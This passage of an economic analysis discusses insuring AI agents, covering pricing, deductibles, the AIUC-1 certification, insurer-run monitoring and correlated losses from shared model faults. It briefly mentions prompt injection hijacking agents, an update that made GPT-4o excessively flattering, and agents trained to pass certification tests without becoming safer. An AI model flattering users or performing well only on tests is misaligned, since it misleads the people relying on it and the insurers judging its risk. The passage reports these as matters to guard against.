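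Trout and colleagues expect adverse selection among agents to be severe by default, because customers know far more than insurers about how they use their agents. Agents differ in purpose and in how well their owners control them, even when they serve the same purpose. One voice agent that gives financial advice may have filters and a person who takes over difficult calls, while another has neither. As evidence that safeguards matter, they cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several developers' models. The results varied widely even though the models were about equally capable.

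Insurers usually use a business's revenue or size to estimate how much it could lose. This works badly for AI. Suppose an airline's AI agent handles 1,000 refunds a month during a trial and 50,000 after full adoption. Expected claims rise 50-fold, but the airline's revenue hardly changes. Trout and colleagues would multiply the cost of a failure by its probability and by actual usage, then adjust for the system's design, the industry and the risk of shared faults.

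They support this with an index of AI incidents relative to usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. After two years, the ratio of incidents to usage was

(2 × 2) ÷ (4.5 × 4.5) ≈ 0.20

of its starting level, a fall of about 80%.

Trout and colleagues treat this as a sign that the technology is maturing, but they acknowledge the data are noisy, cover a short period and combine very different kinds of harm. Users may also have learned where AI works well. The incident half of the index relies on public databases, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures, so it would fall if journalists lost interest in routine chatbot errors. The usage half includes tokens, the units of text that models process, and an agent can use a great many tokens on one task.

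Even if the index is right, claims may not shrink. If a customer's usage grew 20-fold while its incident rate fell by 80%, it would have four times as many incidents, and a premium that ignored usage would soon be too low to cover them. Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive.

Usage can be a poor measure of risk, though. An agent that approves ten large payments a day processes less text than one that answers thousands of questions about baggage. A charge per token would also penalise an airline for having a second agent check the first one's work.

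### Retentions and the counting of losses

A retention gives customers a reason to keep reviewing an agent's work, as in the refund examples, even if the payer doesn't know how they review it. But an AI agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so the contract has to define what counts as one loss.

Suppose an airline's AI agent wrongly refunds 300 travellers $800 each, a total of $240,000, and the deductible is $1,000 per loss. The coverage pays nothing if the contract counts each refund as a separate loss, but $239,000 if it counts them all as one. With a single loss, the airline would also have no financial reason to stop the agent quickly after the second refund, because the payer bears the full cost of every later one. Requiring the airline to pay 20% of each loss avoids both results, since it then bears $160 of every refund however the contract counts them.

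Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state in advance what counts as a single loss, such as whether false answers caused by the same bad dataset count as one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

### High-stakes tasks and required safeguards

A vendor could cover losses from an agent's answers in full but cap coverage at $5,000 for each payment the agent makes. Businesses with dangerous uses would then gain less from signing up, and they would have a reason to keep people in charge of large payments. The vendor wouldn't need to find out what the agent was doing until someone filed a claim. However, a customer could get around the cap by having the agent split a $20,000 payment into four payments of $5,000.

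Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because one such failure could affect thousands of policyholders. This exclusion is hard to apply, because a claims adjuster might have to rerun the same request on the model without the customer's set-up, then check the customer's instructions and training data and the documents the agent consulted. Without good logs, nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's set-up caused the failure.

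This exclusion suits an insurer that covers the businesses using the model. If the model's developer included it in a promise to cover losses, the promise would exclude the failures that alignment work prevents, and the developer would lose most of its financial reason to do that work.

A contract can require the customer to maintain safeguards. One such safeguard could be the "rule of two", which forbids an agent to combine all three abilities in the "lethal trifecta" described earlier. The rule treats making important internal changes the same way as communicating with the outside world. The payer has to know whether the customer was following the rule on the day of the loss, and the answer on last year's application form may be out of date.

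Safeguards with the same name can also differ greatly in strength. Two businesses may both say they defend against prompt injection, in which outside text hijacks an agent. One might use a filter that guesses which messages are malicious, while the other might use a design such as CaMeL, which keeps outside data separate from the instructions that control the agent.

Insurers can also encourage safeguards with discounts instead of requiring them. Cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering inspections. If a safeguard costs $1,500 a year, a 25% discount makes it worthwhile for a business with a $10,500 premium, which saves $2,625, but not for one with a $2,000 premium, which saves $500. This result is sensible if the premiums reflect the risks, but the smaller premium is too low if that business's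 agent can empty its bank account.

### AIUC-1 as a screening test

Under AIUC-1, businesses must prove that an agent is safe before they get coverage. The standard assesses a particular agent, whereas the better-known ISO 42001 certifies how an organisation manages AI in general. AIUC-1 also addresses hallucination, which ISO 42001 doesn't mention. It requires specific protections, such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer, and the agent must pass outside tests.

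The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. *axigetik*, a listing by the consultancy Cabahu on Amazon's software marketplace, lists 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. Outside testers look for behaviours such as angry replies, high-risk advice, bias and deception, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*.

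AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes the steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, helps the company fix them, and then tests the agent with realistic attacks. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. According to Sensiba, a second audit firm, the auditor must examine the live code, settings and logs as well as the paperwork. The controls are reviewed again every year, and the agent undergoes new technical tests at least every three months. AIUC revises the standard quarterly.

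Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the results affect whether AIUC offers insurance and at what price, but it didn't give the size of the discount.

A screening test doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Take equal numbers of the two kinds of airline from earlier, with a 1% and a 7% chance of a failure that costs the payer $200,000. Suppose 90% of the cautious airlines' agents pass and 30% of the risky ones' do. Three quarters of the certified agents then belong to cautious airlines, and the average risk among them is

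0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 7% = 2.5%,

compared with 4% without the test. The expected claim cost falls from $8,000 to $5,000 per customer. One cautious airline in ten loses its chance of coverage.

The case for repeating the tests is strong. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, which would make it eight times as long by the time an annual policy is due for renewal. The customer may well have given its agent new powers by then, too. Ordinary trial runs show how often the agent fails, and deliberate attacks show how much damage a failure could do. Insurers can use both while they wait for claims data, which may be out of date by the time they have enough.

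But the certificate has gaps. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit. A vendor could certify the agent that answers questions and leave out the one that makes payments. It can also meet some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

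### When the tester also sells the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor pays for certification and chooses its auditor. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

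AIUC's founders answer that AIUC would lose money on badly tested agents. That depends on who pays the claims. Suppose an agent brings in a $10,000 premium and has expected claims of $12,000. A company that pays the claims itself loses $2,000 on average by certifying it. A company that only earns a 15% commission makes $1,500, unless the insurer behind it cuts the commission when claims are high. In ElevenLabs' announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says "leading insurers" offer the coverage, which suggests other companies bear at least part of the losses.

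Kvist has also defended outside testing by pointing out that Toyota doesn't run the crash tests on its own cars, Fortune reported. The comparison is fair in that AIUC doesn't build the agents it tests. But AIUC helps a company prepare, examines it and then has a policy to sell. The institute behind the best-known American crash tests was set up by insurers together, but it doesn't earn a premium on each car that passes.

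Like AIUC, Klaimee combines these roles. The start-up, founded in 2026, scores AI agents and then provides liability insurance for them, according to Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*.

The same conflict affects some of the research. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on meeting set performance levels. They disclose that three authors, including Trout, work for AIUC, though the author list shows four with that affiliation. The remaining authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals.

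### Preparing for the test

Companies can rehearse for AIUC-1 with an open-source kit, *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, which includes 209 security tests and is advertised as covering 15 of 20 AIUC-1 requirements. Rehearsal is harmless, even useful, when a company finds a fault and repairs its cause, but it becomes a problem when the company trains the agent to handle the test cases and little else.

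Suppose an agent fails 5% of test cases and 5% of real tasks. After training on cases like those in the test, it fails 0.5% of test cases and 4.5% of real tasks. An insurer that relied on the test score would expect only a ninth of the failures it pays for.

New tests each quarter make this harder, as do tests the vendor can't see beforehand. The surest protection is to check whether agents with good scores have fewer claims. No public data appear to show this yet for AIUC-1. Until they do, an insurer can't tell how large a discount to give for a good score.

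### Monitoring that can block an action

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that launched publicly in October 2026 with $10 million in funding, combines insurance with continuous supervision of AI agents (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026). It inventories every agent a company runs, measures the risk of each, and measures it again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change. It also checks the agents' decisions against the company's own rules and blocks any that break them. Harbor then insures the risk that remains.

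These terms address much of what insurers usually can't see. An inventory could reveal agents that the customer's own managers had forgotten, and the customer can't give an agent more authority halfway through the year without telling the insurer. Harbor argues that an insurer that pays for losses has a strong incentive to measure risk rigorously and make the controls work.

But the customer sets the rules. If an airline's rules allow refunds of up to $50,000, a mistaken refund of $49,000 doesn't break them. Harbor would have to charge customers with loose rules more or refuse to insure them. Some customers might also dismiss their own reviewers because Harbor is watching.

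An insurer with the power to block actions may use it too often, because it pays for losses from the actions it allows but doesn't bear the customer's lost benefit from those it blocks. Suppose a payment is worth $40 to the customer and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $5,000 loss. The payment should go ahead because its value exceeds the expected loss of $25, but an insurer that covers the whole loss saves an expected $25 by blocking it. Letting customers write the rules, as Harbor does, guards against this but weakens the insurer's control.

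It is also unclear how large a loss Harbor could pay. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor plans to put its own money behind the remaining risk. Harbor's $10 million in funding is less than half the $25 million limit on Armilla's AI policies, so it would probably need another insurer's help to compete for large customers.

Trout and colleagues want model developers and cloud companies to supply insurers with similar information, much as Google Cloud already shares reports on customers' security settings. A developer could report which tools an agent uses, whether its filters are on, and whether a customer-support agent has started giving financial advice. A vendor that provides its own coverage may already hold this data, but its customers would still have to accept that how they use the product can raise their price.

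The evidence that monitoring reduces losses comes from cyber insurance and is mixed. The quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%, far better than the market, and Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to closer supervision of customers. But this group was selected for low loss ratios, so part of the gap must be luck. A German survey is more persuasive. Over four years, losses rose by about 70% at insured businesses and about 250% across the economy, though the insured businesses may have been better run from the start.

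### Premiums that follow the vendor's safety

An insurer can also adjust what it charges the vendor. As in the earlier investment example, passing on only part of the savings can be enough to make alignment work profitable for the vendor. But the insurer has to be able to tell that the product has become safer.

An insurer can judge a vendor's risk reasonably well from past claims if the vendor has 1,000 customers, each with a 4% chance of a claim per year. The vendor would expect about 40 claims a year, or 20 if it halved the risk. With only 50 such customers, it would have at most one claim in about 40% of years even if it had improved nothing, so past claims are nearly useless. The insurer then has to rely on tests, which the vendor may train its product to pass without reducing the risk.

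Insurers can learn more by pooling their claims. In response to rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists studied confidential claims together and developed safer practices. Doctors who adopted them got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many in the field consider the project a major cause. AI insurers have so far had little reason to share data that might give them an advantage over competitors.

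### Why limits remain even with good screening

Screening separates risky customers from cautious ones, but both may depend on the same model and so share its flaws. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and withdrew it a week later. Researchers found a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on it.

Suppose a shared fault strikes in any year with probability q and raises the average claim per customer from m0 to m1. Let n be the number of customers, and let v measure how much one customer's claims vary for reasons of its own. The variance of the average claim is

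v/n + q(1 − q)(m1 − m0)².

As n grows, the first part shrinks towards zero. The second part stays the same however many customers there are.

Take customers with a 4% chance of a $200,000 claim, so m0 is $8,000. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a model fault that causes 30% of them to claim, which makes m1 $60,000. The second part is then

0.02 × 0.98 × ($52,000)² ≈ 53 million,

and its square root, the standard deviation, is $7,280. This is roughly how far the average claim tends to stray from its expected level:

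| Customers | Standard deviation with no shared fault | With a 2% chance of a shared fault |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $3,920 | $8,350 |
| 1,000 | $1,240 | $7,390 |
| 10,000 | $390 | $7,290 |
| 100,000 | $120 | $7,280 |

A payer that charged each customer the true expected cost, $9,040, would still be short about $51 million in a bad year with 1,000 customers, or about $510 million with 10,000.

Better screening does little to reduce this risk. If it halved ordinary claims to $4,000 but a model fault still cost $60,000 per customer, the standard deviation could not fall below $7,840, slightly more than before. Alignment work that cut the chance of the fault from 2% to 0.5% would lower the floor to about $3,670.

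An insurer could also divide its customers equally between two models with unrelated faults, which would lower the floor from $7,280 to about $5,150. A vendor with one model can't do this. Even an insurer can do it only to a limited extent, because three developers account for more than 80% of deployments. Many businesses do, however, keep a second developer's model as a backup.

Low payout limits are the simplest protection. If the payer owed at most $50,000 per customer, the bad year with 1,000 customers would cost it $15 million instead of $60 million. Trout and colleagues report that insurers now control their exposure to shared faults with limits in the tens of millions of dollars per policy and with exclusions.

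### What restrictions cost the buyer

Under a $50,000 limit, the airline that loses $250,000 to its refund agent would bear $200,000 of the loss. Every other restriction also burdens customers who have done nothing wrong. A careful airline may fail a test by bad luck, have a useful payment blocked unnecessarily, or be unable to prove that a person approved a refund.

Suppose half of a vendor's customers are careful airlines with a 4% chance of the $250,000 loss and half are risky ones with a 10% chance. As before, bearing a risk feels 20% worse than paying its expected cost. The vendor could offer three kinds of coverage:

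| Coverage | What a careful airline expects to receive | What that is worth to it | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything, for anyone | $10,000 | $12,000 | $17,500 |
| Up to $200,000 after a $25,000 deductible, if a person approves refunds | $7,200 | $8,640 | $8,200 |
| The same, but with a $50,000 limit and no model faults | $900 | $1,080 | $1,900 |

The second and third prices include $1,000 a year for checking each customer. Risky airlines avoid both because they refuse to have a person approve refunds. In one case out of ten, the careful airline can't prove its claim. Half of all failures are model faults.

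The careful airline buys only the second kind. Full coverage costs too much because the risky airlines raise its price. The narrowest coverage is worth less than its $1,900 price, more than half of which pays for checking who qualifies. In a Geneva Association report that Trout and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated coverage of generative AI, though they were probably imagining coverage closer to the first row than the last.
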